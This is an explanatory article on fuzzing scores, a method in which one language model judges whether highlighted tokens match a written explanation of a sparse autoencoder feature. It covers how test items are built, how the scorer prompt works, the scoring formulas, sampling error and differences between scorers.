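# Fuzzing scores: testing whether a feature's explanation picks out the tokens that activate it

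## Features, explanations and the question that fuzzing asks

A fuzzing score measures how well a short written explanation picks out the tokens that activate one feature of a language model. A feature is a unit that researchers extract from the model's internal computation and treat as a candidate concept. One language model, the explainer, describes what the feature seems to respond to. Another, the scorer (often the same model with a different prompt), reads that explanation alongside short texts in which some tokens are marked with << and >>, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the explanation describes. Some of the marks are correct and others are deliberately wrong, and the score depends on how well the scorer tells them apart. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, introduced the test in July 2024.

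### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. A neuron is one entry in this list. Early on, researchers looked for the meaning of single neurons, but many neurons have no single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity. A likely cause, though still a hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

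A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token and rewrites it as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active at this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training pushes the sum to match $\mathbf{x}$ closely and penalises activity, so that only a few of the $f_i$ differ from zero at any one token. There are usually many more features than neurons. For example, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Training does not require a feature to match an idea that a person could name, so each feature needs an explanation, and that explanation needs to be tested.

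There are too many features to explain by hand. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that covers every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that explaining the whole collection would take tens of millions of explanations. At one minute per feature, one person would need about eighty working years to explain ten million. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, now lets users search 50 million features and similar vectors.

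### From recorded activity to a tested explanation

The pipeline for producing and checking explanations has three steps, and Paulo and colleagues ran a typical version. They first passed ten million tokens of web text through the model in batches of 256 and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. This step loses some features. In one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% were never active in the sample, and 30% were active at most 200 times.

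The explainer then receives a selection of contexts, short texts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens between << and >> and their strengths listed underneath. One worked example in its prompt includes "he was <<over the moon>> to find" and "laughing <<till the cows come home>>", with the sample answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Some papers call the explanation an interpretation, a label or a description. The choice of contexts can change the explanation considerably. For one feature, the explainer received only the most strongly activating contexts and described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it received contexts from the whole range of strengths, its explanation also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy.

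In the last step, a scorer receives the explanation and contexts that the explainer has not seen. It has no access to the model under study or to the recorded activity, and the explanation is meant to be its only guide. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), most evaluations of how interpretable SAEs are rely on this explain-then-score procedure. The scorer's task varies between evaluations.

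### Simulation

The original task dates from before SAEs came into wide use. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain neurons of the older model GPT-2 and then simulate them: given only the explanation, GPT-4 predicted how active the neuron would be at every token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activity. With $a_t$ for the true activation at token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ for the predicted one and bars for the means over all tokens, it is

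$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. The test contexts are usually a mix of random ones and those that activate the neuron most strongly. OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and found over 1,000 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

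Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. For five contexts, EleutherAI measured about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, compared with fewer than 800 prompt tokens and about 12 output tokens when the scorer only had to answer yes or no for each context. At July 2024 prices and five contexts per feature, simulating a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost $96,000, compared with roughly $2,500 for the yes-or-no tests. A cheaper variant of simulation makes all its predictions in one pass. Paulo and colleagues estimated that it costs about five times as much as fuzzing, but it needs internal probabilities that the providers of the best closed models do not release.

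EleutherAI also objected that simulation can reward explanations that are too broad. For example, a feature might be active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because it covers every case in which the feature is active and many in which it is not. "Stop after don't" is too narrow and has high precision but low recall, since it misses the cases after "won't". A simulator given the broad explanation will mark every "stop", yet its predictions can still correlate highly with the feature's activations because a handful of test contexts will seldom contain a "stop" on which the feature is inactive.

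### An explanation as a yes-or-no classifier

EleutherAI treated an explanation as a classifier, a rule for deciding whether a feature is active on a given piece of text. In support of this approach, Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a feature's recorded activity is almost all zeros. They argue that correctly predicting when a feature is active, and using its average active strength each time, would already capture most of the variance.

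How much it captures is easy to work out. Suppose that a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and that its strength on those tokens has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The on-off predictor then captures this share of the variance:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and a standard deviation half the size of the mean, the share is 80%. With a standard deviation equal to the mean, it drops to 50%. (Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, proves the matching formula for the correlation in a special case, where only the centre token of each context is active.) So the argument requires both sparsity and strengths that do not vary too much once the feature is on. Where both hold, telling zero from non-zero is most of the task, and a yes-or-no test loses little, though it cannot check whether the explanation accounts for strong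 activity in one place and weak activity in another.

Detection is the simplest test of this kind. The scorer reads the explanation and a few unmarked contexts (five at a time in EleutherAI's set-up) and answers for each one whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Because the answers take only about half a line of output, the test can draw on activating contexts of every strength, from the weakest tenth to the strongest, and mix them with random contexts in which the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues call detection more "forgiving" than simulation because the scorer does not have to find the token that activates the feature.

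### One fuzzing item

Fuzzing keeps the yes-or-no answer and brings the tokens back. The scorer's prompt contains a worked example built on this explanation: "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." Among the texts that follow are these two:

- `Getty Images Patriots << tight end>> Rob Gronkowski had his boss`
- `You should know this << about>> offensive line coaches: they are large, demanding << men>>`

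The correct verdict on the first text is 1 (correctly marked), because the marked words name a position, as the explanation describes. The second text is also about football and contains the words "offensive line", but the correct verdict is 0 because the marked words are "about" and "men", neither of which names a position. A scorer that considered only the topic would accept both texts. To reject the second, a scorer has to compare the marked words with the explanation.

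The scorer therefore has a narrower task than in detection, which is to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. This is still much easier than simulation, because the scorer only has to check a proposed answer, not produce one. For example, Paulo and colleagues explained one feature of Gemma 2 9B as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", with a remark about requests for specific data. The explanation scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. In simulation, the scorer had to predict which parts of a web address would activate the feature, and the explanation gave little information about that. In fuzzing, the marks were either on pieces of a link or on something that was plainly not a link, so the scorer could answer correctly without identifying which piece activated the feature. An explanation can thus get a high fuzzing score even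 if it locates the feature only roughly.

How rough an explanation can be and still score well depends on where the wrong marks go. Some implementations mark inactive tokens in a context where the feature is active elsewhere, while others mark random tokens in a context where the feature is not active at all.

### The name and the history

The name comes from software testing, where fuzzing a program means feeding it random or malformed input to see whether it crashes. Barton Miller named the practice in 1988, when he set it as a class project at the University of Wisconsin. EleutherAI drew the comparison because its test was also meant to expose specific weak points in an explanation. The parallel is loose, since a software fuzzer looks for an input that breaks the program, while a fuzzing score averages over many items, most of them ordinary. In both cases, passing many random tests does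 not prove that there are no faults.

EleutherAI published the method in a blog post of 30 July 2024, with a code library called sae-auto-interp. The scorer did well enough when the marks were correct, but the post reports that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. It also acknowledged that detection and fuzzing shared simulation's bias towards broad explanations as long as the counterexamples were random. Paulo and colleagues followed with the fuller account in October 2024, which included fuzzing as one of five new scoring methods. It appeared in 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

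By then the library had a successor, EleutherAI's delphi, which Parkhamchuk and Payne call the current standard for labelling features in *Automating interpretability with agents*. Neuronpedia displays fuzzing scores beside many of its explanations, under the label *eleuther_fuzz*. Chen found that the site's server still computes these scores with a modified copy of the older sae-auto-interp, which places its marks by different rules than delphi does.

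## Building the test items: which tokens are highlighted

To build a test item, the software cuts short contexts out of the recorded text, selects some of them by how strongly the feature is active, and then highlights the active tokens. In EleutherAI's delphi, a constructor builds the contexts, and a sampler divides them into one set for the explainer and another for the scorer. Every step involves a choice that can change the score even when the explanation stays the same.

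### Cutting the contexts

Paulo and colleagues let the active tokens fall anywhere inside their 32-token contexts. Short contexts reduce the compute needed for the test, since the scorer processes about 200 of them for each feature. But they can cut off relevant text. If a feature is active on a pronoun because of a name fifty tokens earlier, the name won't appear in the context given to the explainer or the scorer. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that contexts this short make features with complex patterns hard to explain, although slight changes in length made little difference to their scores.

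Building the test items also requires choosing where to place the peak, the token on which the feature is most active. The older library, EleutherAI's *sae-auto-interp*, searched the recorded activity for the windows with the highest activation. Many of the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia use contexts of 17 tokens with the peak in the middle. Across 500 features of GPT-2 small, Chen found the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating contexts. Newer runs on a Gemma 2 model use contexts of 127 tokens, and the peak can be anywhere in them.

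Centring guarantees some text on both sides of the peak. Without centring, if the peak is equally likely to fall on any of 32 positions, a quarter of the contexts will have fewer than eight tokens before it. Only the peak token and those before it can affect the activation there, because GPT-2 and Gemma process text from left to right. About half of a centred context therefore has no effect on the peak. Centring also makes the peak's position predictable, which a scorer could exploit without using the explanation.

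### Sampling from weak to strong

Most features are active at many different strengths, so Paulo and colleagues divided each feature's activating contexts into deciles, from the weakest tenth to the strongest. They drew ten contexts from each decile, 100 in all, and added 100 in which the feature was inactive. A test that used only the strongest contexts would check the explanation against the feature's clearest cases, which are a small part of its activity. The weak cases are harder to score. In its July 2024 experiments, EleutherAI found that weak activations tended to be less related to the concept the feature seemed to represent, especially in smaller SAEs.

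Rare features can drop out before sampling starts. An example configuration that EleutherAI published for an early version of delphi requires at least 200 contexts per feature. A rule like this would exclude at least about 30% of the features in the large Gemma SAE described earlier.

The explainer needs a sample too. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of drawing it on more than 500 features, always testing the result on all ten deciles:

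| Contexts given to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Middle half of scores | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all quantiles of strength | 0.77 | 0.69–0.87 | 0.74 |
| Random activating contexts | 0.76 | 0.68–0.86 | 0.74 |
| Strongest contexts only | 0.73 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.72 |

Randomly assigned explanations had a median fuzzing score of 0.51. The 0.04 gap between the top and bottom rows is about a sixth of the difference between that score and a typical explanation's. The number of contexts the explainer saw had a similar effect. The median was 0.73 with ten contexts and 0.76 with forty, and it rose no further with sixty.

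Explanations based on the strongest contexts were better at rejecting contexts in which the feature was inactive, but they did worse on the lower deciles, where they missed activity that did not fit the narrow description. For the "buffer" feature, for example, the explanation that covered only things that separate or protect scored 0.80 in fuzzing, while the one that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy scored 0.95.

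For another feature, the result was the opposite. When shown the strongest contexts, the explainer described food and events involving food, often leftovers, and this explanation scored 0.89. When shown contexts of every strength, it gave a vague explanation about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and this scored only 0.57. The weak contexts apparently obscured a pattern that was clear in the strong ones.

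So broad sampling's better median does not mean it explains every feature better. Some of its advantage also comes from the test, because with broad sampling the explainer and the scorer see contexts from the same distribution. Paulo and colleagues note that the difference would disappear if the test used only the strongest contexts. The better explanation of "buffer" depends on whether one wants to know what the feature does at its strongest or everywhere it is active.

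### Highlighting the active tokens

For a correct item, the software puts << and >> around the tokens on which the feature is active. Neighbouring active tokens share one pair of delimiters, so a whole phrase can appear as a single highlight. Some versions leave out the weaker tokens. If $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1, the highlighted set is

$$M=\{\,t : a_t>0 \ \text{ and }\ a_t\ge \tau\,\max_s a_s\,\}$$

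where the maximum is taken over the tokens of that one context. With $\tau=0$, every active token is highlighted. EleutherAI introduced the threshold as an option for the explainer's contexts, because some features are active on so many tokens that the important ones are hard to see. The code behind Neuronpedia's scores also applies a threshold to the scorer's correct items, at 0.3 of the maximum.

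A strict threshold can make a correct highlight look wrong. For example, the three tokens of the idiom "over the moon", from the explainer's prompt, have activations of 5, 6 and 9. At a threshold of 0.3, the cut-off is 2.7 and the whole phrase is highlighted. At 0.7, which EleutherAI used when explaining the features of one small circuit, the cut-off is 6.3 and only "moon" is highlighted. A scorer given the explanation "common idioms" would probably accept the whole phrase but could reasonably reject "moon" on its own.

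Under the scorer's instructions, an item is correct if every highlighted token represents the feature, even if other tokens that represent it are not highlighted. Tokens below the threshold therefore do not affect how correct items are judged, and covering them does not raise an explanation's score.

### Placing the wrong highlights

The July 2024 design, called active fuzzing, puts the wrong highlights in contexts that also activate the feature. EleutherAI drew seven contexts from each decile, highlighted the active tokens in five of them, and highlighted randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. Ten deciles gave 70 items, 50 correct and 20 wrong. Each wrong item had as many highlighted tokens as the average item, so that the amount of highlighting would not differ much between the two groups. Because every text activates the feature somewhere, the scorer cannot use the kind of text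 to tell correct items from wrong ones and has to judge the highlighted words.

Default fuzzing makes its wrong items by highlighting random tokens in contexts where the feature is not active. Delphi offers both designs through its `fuzz_type` setting. According to a comment in EleutherAI's code, "active" highlights non-activating tokens in activating contexts, and "default" highlights a set number of tokens in non-activating ones. The preset is still "default" in a later version of the code, so anyone who runs fuzzing without changing it gets wrong items from non-activating contexts.

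The feature for American football positions from the scorer's prompt can supply an item of each kind. The texts below come from the published prompts, with the wrong highlights added here by hand:

- Correct: `Getty Images Patriots<< tight end>> Rob Gronkowski had his boss`
- Wrong, active fuzzing: `Getty Images<< Patriots>> tight end Rob Gronkowski had<< his>> boss`
- Wrong, default fuzzing: `names of months used<< in>> The Lord<< of>> the Rings: the`

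The feature responds to the names of football positions, so to reject the active item, a scorer has to distinguish those names from other football words. "Patriots" is a football team, so a scorer that only looked for football words might accept the item, though it should still reject it because of "his". The default item is easier to reject because its text is about *The Lord of the Rings*, which has nothing to do with football positions, so the scorer doesn't need to look at the highlights.

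The difference matters for rough explanations like the one for web addresses, which did far better in fuzzing than in simulation. In default fuzzing, a wrong highlight will usually be on ordinary text, but in active fuzzing it can be on another part of the same link, where the explanation gives the scorer no reason to reject it. The same explanation could therefore get a noticeably lower score in active fuzzing.

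Default fuzzing has practical advantages. Detection already needs non-activating contexts, and delphi can pass the same ones to both scorers. Active fuzzing, by contrast, needs inactive tokens to highlight, and a context may not have enough of them if the feature is active on most of it.

It is not always clear which design produced a published score. Paulo and colleagues describe fuzzing as highlighting random non-activating tokens in activating contexts, which is the active design. But their experiments score each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts, which fits the default design better. EleutherAI keeps the paper's code in a separate branch of delphi, `article_version`, which should be checked before trying to reproduce the numbers.

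### How many tokens to highlight

Matching the average number of highlights does not make the correct and wrong items look alike. Suppose four correct items have 1, 1, 2 and 5 highlighted tokens. The average is 2.25, so if the software rounds up, every wrong item gets three highlights, while no correct item has three.

The threshold can widen the gap between the number of highlights in wrong and correct items. According to Chen, the code behind Neuronpedia's scores highlights only tokens above 0.3 of the maximum activation in correct items, but sets the number of highlights in wrong items by counting all active tokens in the activating contexts. In the GPT-2 runs, wrong items had 3.6 highlighted tokens on average and correct ones had 1.9. In the Gemma runs, the averages were 19.9 and 9.2. The number of highlights can therefore reveal which items are correct without the explanation. Neuronpedia,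 however, describes the wrong items as having the same proportion of tokens highlighted as the activating contexts.

The number of items also differs from the description. Neuronpedia lists ten contexts from each of ten quantiles and 100 non-activating contexts, as in the paper, but the stored GPT-2 runs that Chen examined in 2026 contain 20 activating contexts and five non-activating ones. Neuronpedia's score gives equal weight to the share of correct highlights accepted and the share of wrong highlights rejected. One changed verdict on a wrong highlight therefore moves the score by 0.10 when there are five such items, but by only 0.005 when there are 100. A difference of 0.05 between two features in the stored runs can be smaller than the effect of a single verdict.

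### Making the wrong items harder

Random highlights seldom test the boundaries of an explanation. If a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but the test can reveal this only if a wrong highlight falls on a "stop" that follows neither word. If "stop" makes up one in 10,000 tokens and the test has 100 wrong items with four highlights each, the chance that any of the 400 highlights lands on a "stop" is only about 4%. Active fuzzing hardly improves the odds, because a 32-token context that contains "don't stop" will rarely contain a second, inactive "stop". Paulo and colleagues make the same point about random non-activating contexts, which usually lack the token and so cannot show whether the feature is active on it in general or only in certain surroundings.

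One remedy is to choose the non-activating contexts by similarity. Delphi can convert contexts into embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) and search for non-activating contexts that resemble the activating ones. For the football feature, this might find a match report that mentions no positions. In default fuzzing, such a context could not easily be rejected by topic, although the highlights would still fall on random words. Turning this option on also switches Delphi to an explainer that receives non-activating contexts alongside the activating ones, so a change in score could come from harder items or from different explanations.

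EleutherAI also considered building counterexamples from related features, whose directions in the SAE are close to that of the feature under test. A context that activates a related feature but not the one under test would be a hard counterexample. The method has to account for features that are often active together, which EleutherAI's first version did not do thoroughly.

Two further proposals from July 2024, neither of which EleutherAI had tried, would make counterexamples by editing the activating text. The first is to replace an activating token with a synonym on which the feature is inactive. For example, "don't stop" might become "don't halt", with "halt" highlighted. The scorer would reject this item if the explanation named the word "stop", but accept it if the explanation was a looser one about telling someone not to cease. This would test whether an explanation identifies the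 right group of tokens.

The other proposal is to keep the token and change its surroundings. A masked language model, which fills in blanks in a text, would replace the relevant words around the token before the highlights are added. For example, it might change "Don't stop here" to "the bus stop here". If the feature no longer activates on "stop", the explanation "the word stop" is too broad. If the feature stays active, an explanation that requires "don't" depends too much on the context. Both proposals would require running the model and its SAE again on every edited text, because the recorded activations only cover the original wording.

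### What to record

van der Ben and colleagues found that the fuzzing score of the same feature shifts with the corpus and with the random draw of contexts, and they propose a minimum reporting checklist for scores of this kind. For someone else to rebuild a set of fuzzing items, the record needs at least the following:

- The corpus, the number of tokens and the length of the stretches that the model read, along with the treatment of the marker at the start of each text. Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's stored contexts and got a median correlation with the stored values of 0.978 with the marker and 0.082 without it. Delphi used to keep activations on this marker unless told otherwise, and now filters them out by default.
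- The length of the contexts and the actual position of the peak. The name of a setting is not enough. Chen found that delphi's `center_examples` works the wrong way round: "True" leaves the contexts uncentred, and "False" puts the peak at a fixed position three quarters of the way through.
- The number of contexts from each decile, separately for the explainer and the scorer, and whether any context went to both. Chen found such an overlap in delphi.
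- The threshold for correct highlights, and the maximum to which it applies.
- The design, active or default, with the number of correct and wrong items, the source of any non-activating contexts, and the rule for how many tokens to highlight and where.
- The random seed and the exact version of the code. Delphi's preset seed is 22.

The simplest way to preserve most of this is to save the finished items. Neuronpedia stored the scorer's verdicts but not the positions of the highlights, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The reconstruction relied on how the code resets its random seed before choosing the wrong highlights and later shuffles the items from the resulting random state. The order of the stored items therefore depends on the seed and the number of tokens highlighted. Chen ran a fixed version of the code on 2,030 stored runs and reproduced the order of every one. When the number of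 highlights was off by one, the order matched in only 18% of them. The match supports the reconstructed positions of the wrong highlights, but the 0.3 threshold for the correct ones involves no randomness, and Chen could check it only against the code. We don't know which version of the code Neuronpedia used for the stored runs, because its 2025 installation did not specify one.

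## Asking the scorer and computing the score

The software sends the items to the scorer in small batches, collects a yes or no for each, and combines the answers into a single score. The wording of the prompt, the formula and the choice of scorer can each change the score.

### The prompt

The prompt that Paulo and colleagues published starts with general instructions, including a warning that some examples might be mislabelled. Next come worked examples, the explanation under test, and five items in shuffled order. The scorer must reply with only a Python list, such as `[1,0,0,1,1]`, where 1 accepts a highlight and 0 rejects it, so it gives no reasons for its verdicts. At five items per call, a feature with 200 items takes 40 calls.

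According to the instructions, all, some, or none of the items could be correct. With 50 correct and 20 wrong items in random order, about one batch in six contains no wrong item, and a scorer that always rejected at least one item would reject a correct highlight in those batches.

One of the worked examples applies the strict rule, that every marked token must represent the feature, to a partly right highlight:

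`LSU<< defensive>> end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks << to the>>`

The explanation is the one about American football positions. "Defensive" is part of a position's name but "to the" is not, and there is no partial credit, so the answer is 0.

The worked examples are much less strict about meaning. The explanation ends with "specifically the tight end position", yet the sample answers accept "running backs", "tackle" and "guard", which are other positions. A scorer that follows these examples will reject stray tokens but may ignore qualifications like "specifically", which often distinguish a precise explanation from a vague one.

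### How the strict rule affects the score

The software never builds a partly right item on purpose. A highlight becomes partly right when the explanation fails to cover one of the active tokens or covers one of the inactive ones.

The rule penalises long highlights in correct items. If a scorer recognises each active token as a match with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it will accept 90% of highlights with two tokens but only 63% of those with nine. Two and nine are roughly the average numbers of highlighted tokens that Chen found for Neuronpedia's GPT-2 and Gemma runs. Judgements about neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the actual drop is probably smaller.

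The rule reduces the penalty for loose explanations on wrong items. Suppose an explanation fits one in five inactive tokens. If a wrong item has one highlighted token, the scorer will accept it 20% of the time. If it has three, all of them have to fit, which happens only 0.8% of the time, so the scorer will reject almost every such item and the looseness will hardly lower the score.

### Worked examples from a different test

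The worked examples match active fuzzing better than default fuzzing. Their wrong highlights are all in texts about football, and the instructions describe every text as containing the feature. Every text does contain it in active fuzzing, but default fuzzing takes its wrong items from texts where the feature is inactive.

With default fuzzing and equal numbers of correct and wrong items, the instructions are false for half of the texts. It is unclear how much this matters. The false instructions might lead the scorer to look for a far-fetched link between an unrelated text and the explanation. But the worked examples are harder than the wrong items that follow, which might make the scorer more careful. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same instructions in 2026, but they describe fuzzing as a test within activating texts, where the instructions are accurate.

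### Three formulas

Every verdict falls into one of four groups. Let $TP$ be the number of correct highlights that the scorer accepts and $FN$ the number that it rejects. Let $TN$ be the number of wrong highlights that it rejects and $FP$ the number that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the mean of two rates:

$$\text{BA}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Neuronpedia uses this formula. Paulo and colleagues report plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, but with 100 correct and 100 wrong items the two are identical. The default pipeline of delphi, as EleutherAI documents it, logs the four counts together with another measure, F1:

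$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

EleutherAI chose balanced accuracy in July 2024 because its items were unbalanced, with 50 correct and 20 wrong. The table below shows why the imbalance matters by comparing a scorer that makes some use of the explanation with two that ignore it, all on one feature with that mix of items.

| Scorer | Correct highlights accepted | Wrong highlights rejected | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
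|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the explanation | 40 of 50 | 14 of 20 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Always says yes | 50 of 50 | 0 of 20 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Always says no | 0 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The scorer that always says yes gets the same F1 as the one that uses the explanation. F1 leaves out $TN$, so it gives no direct credit for rejecting wrong highlights, which is the only thing that separates a working test from automatic approval. The F1 for always saying yes also depends on the share of items that are correct, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing that share. If the share is $\pi$, always saying yes gets an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 0.67 for equal numbers of correct and wrong items and 0.89 for Neuronpedia's stored mix of 20 correct and 5 wrong.

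Balanced accuracy hides which kind of error the scorer makes. In EleutherAI's early experiments, the scorer's main fault was accepting wrong highlights. When Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B on items from 500 GPT-2 features, the main fault was rejecting correct ones. The model rejected about 97% of the wrong highlights, but its balanced accuracy of 0.861 implies that it accepted only about 75% of the correct ones. The two experiments used different models, and EleutherAI placed the wrong highlights in activating texts while Chen placed them in non-activating ones, so the change can't be attributed to better scorers alone. Reporting accuracy separately for correct and wrong highlights would make such differences visible.

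### Scores from token probabilities

A scorer that answers 1 may be almost certain or nearly undecided. Where the software can read the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, it can use this information, and delphi has an option for doing so. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of answering 1 for item $x$. Take one correct item $x_+$ and one wrong item $x_-$ at random. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the correct item has the higher probability, with ties counting half:

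$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr[s(x_+)>s(x_-)]+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(x_+)=s(x_-)]$$

Again, an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the items, not on a cut-off between yes and no. Suppose a scorer gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 to three correct items and 0.20 and 0.05 to two wrong ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it rejects all five and its balanced accuracy is 0.50, but its AUROC is 1 because every correct item ranks above every wrong one.

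The gap can be large in practice too. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers rather than generating text. On 50 GPT-2 features, its fuzzing verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 0.797 at a cut-off of 0.5, while its AUROC was 0.949. A reader who compared that AUROC with another scorer's balanced accuracy would see a big improvement due entirely to the difference in formulas.

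When the scorer returns only 0 or 1, though, the two measures are equal. With $a$ for the share of correct highlights accepted and $r$ for the share of wrong ones rejected, the AUROC is

$$ar+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-r)+(1-a)r\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}(a+r)$$

which is the balanced accuracy. van der Ben and colleagues report fuzzing as an AUC (another name for the same area), but their prompt asks for zeros and ones. If they computed it from those answers alone, it is balanced accuracy under another name.

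### Sampling error

A fuzzing score is an estimate from a limited number of items. If the items are independent, with $P$ correct and $N$ wrong ones, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{P}+\frac{r(1-r)}{N}}$$

If both rates for a feature are 0.76, a test with 100 correct and 100 wrong items has a standard error of about 0.03, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.70 to 0.82. With 20 correct and 5 wrong items, as in the GPT-2 runs on Neuronpedia, the standard error is about 0.11 and the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.97. The five wrong items account for four fifths of the variance in the smaller test. Splitting the same 25 items almost evenly would reduce the standard error to about 0.09.

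Averages over many features are much more precise. Over 500 features with 20 and 5 items each, the error from sampling items falls to about 0.005. The stored runs are therefore enough to estimate the average score across features, but they give only a rough estimate for any single feature.

These figures are probably too low, because items are not fully independent. The scorer judges five at a time, and one misreading of the explanation can affect many verdicts in the same direction. Scores also vary with the wording of the explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues scored each explanation and three paraphrases of it on the same texts, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. The share was 0.24 on one model and 0.27 on another for fuzzing, compared with 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation. A low share can also mean that the features differ little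 in their true scores. Because the texts were the same, they cannot explain the variation between paraphrases, so adding more texts would not necessarily remove it.

### Reading a score

Since 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score of 0.76 looks mediocre. Some reference points from Paulo and colleagues help put it in context:

| Case | Median fuzzing score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
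| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.45–0.57 |
| Randomly initialised SAE | 0.55 | 0.50–0.60 |
| SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.67–0.86 |
| Human-written explanations | 0.75 | 0.66–0.85 |

The random explanations show how well a scorer does when the explanation is unrelated to the feature. The features of the untrained, randomly initialised SAE are arbitrary directions, but the explainer still writes an explanation for each one from its activating contexts. This SAE's median score is only 0.04 higher. The trained SAE's median is about halfway between that of the random explanations and a perfect score.

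The human-written explanations for 100 features scored no higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that replacing the explainer with a careful person would not bring scores close to 1. Some features may have no short description, and the scorer makes mistakes even when the description is good.

With 100 correct and 100 wrong items, sampling error alone would put the middle half of the random explanations' scores within about 0.02 of the median, but the middle half actually extends 0.06 on either side. Some random explanations apparently fit the feature by accident, and others fit the wrong highlights better than the correct ones. A single score of 0.57 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right, even with 200 items. These reference points depend on the items and the scorer, so a different set-up needs its own random baseline.

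### The choice of scorer

Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three scorers. The median fuzzing score was 0.70 with Llama 8B, 0.76 with Llama 70B and 0.76 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Llama 8B wrote the explanations, the median was also 0.70, compared with 0.76 for Llama 70B. A drop of 0.06 could therefore come from either a weaker scorer or a weaker explainer. EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes correlate and suggested that a calibration curve could convert one scale into another.

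Scores also differ between larger models. On the same stored GPT-2 items, Chen found an average of 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B. When Chen ran the Llama model again locally, with the same items and explanations, it scored 0.861. This change of 0.049 is almost as large as the gap between the two models. Chance variation in individual answers should mostly average out over 500 features, so the change more likely comes from differences in how the model was run. One possible cause is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Neuronpedia lists 0.7, while Chen's run used 1. Two scores may therefore not be comparable even if the same model produced them.

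In 2024, Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B, using 100 contexts per feature. Fuzzing would cost $676, detection $588 and one-pass simulation $3,600. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fuzzing would cost $6,200 and token-by-token simulation $219,100. The software could cache and reuse nearly three quarters of the input for fuzzing. In 2026, Chen estimated that detection with Jev would cost $58 for the same number of features and contexts.

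### When scoring fails

The software can only use a reply that it can read as a list of the right length. In Chen's tests, Llama 3.1 70B failed to provide one in 16 of 8,102 calls, while Google's Gemma 3 27B failed in 2,017, or 25%. Most of Gemma's failed replies were malformed lists, for example with stray text or doubled commas. Another 331 had no complete list, and 91 had the wrong number of answers. The remaining 210 had a trailing comma, which Python accepts, so a more tolerant parser could have recovered them.

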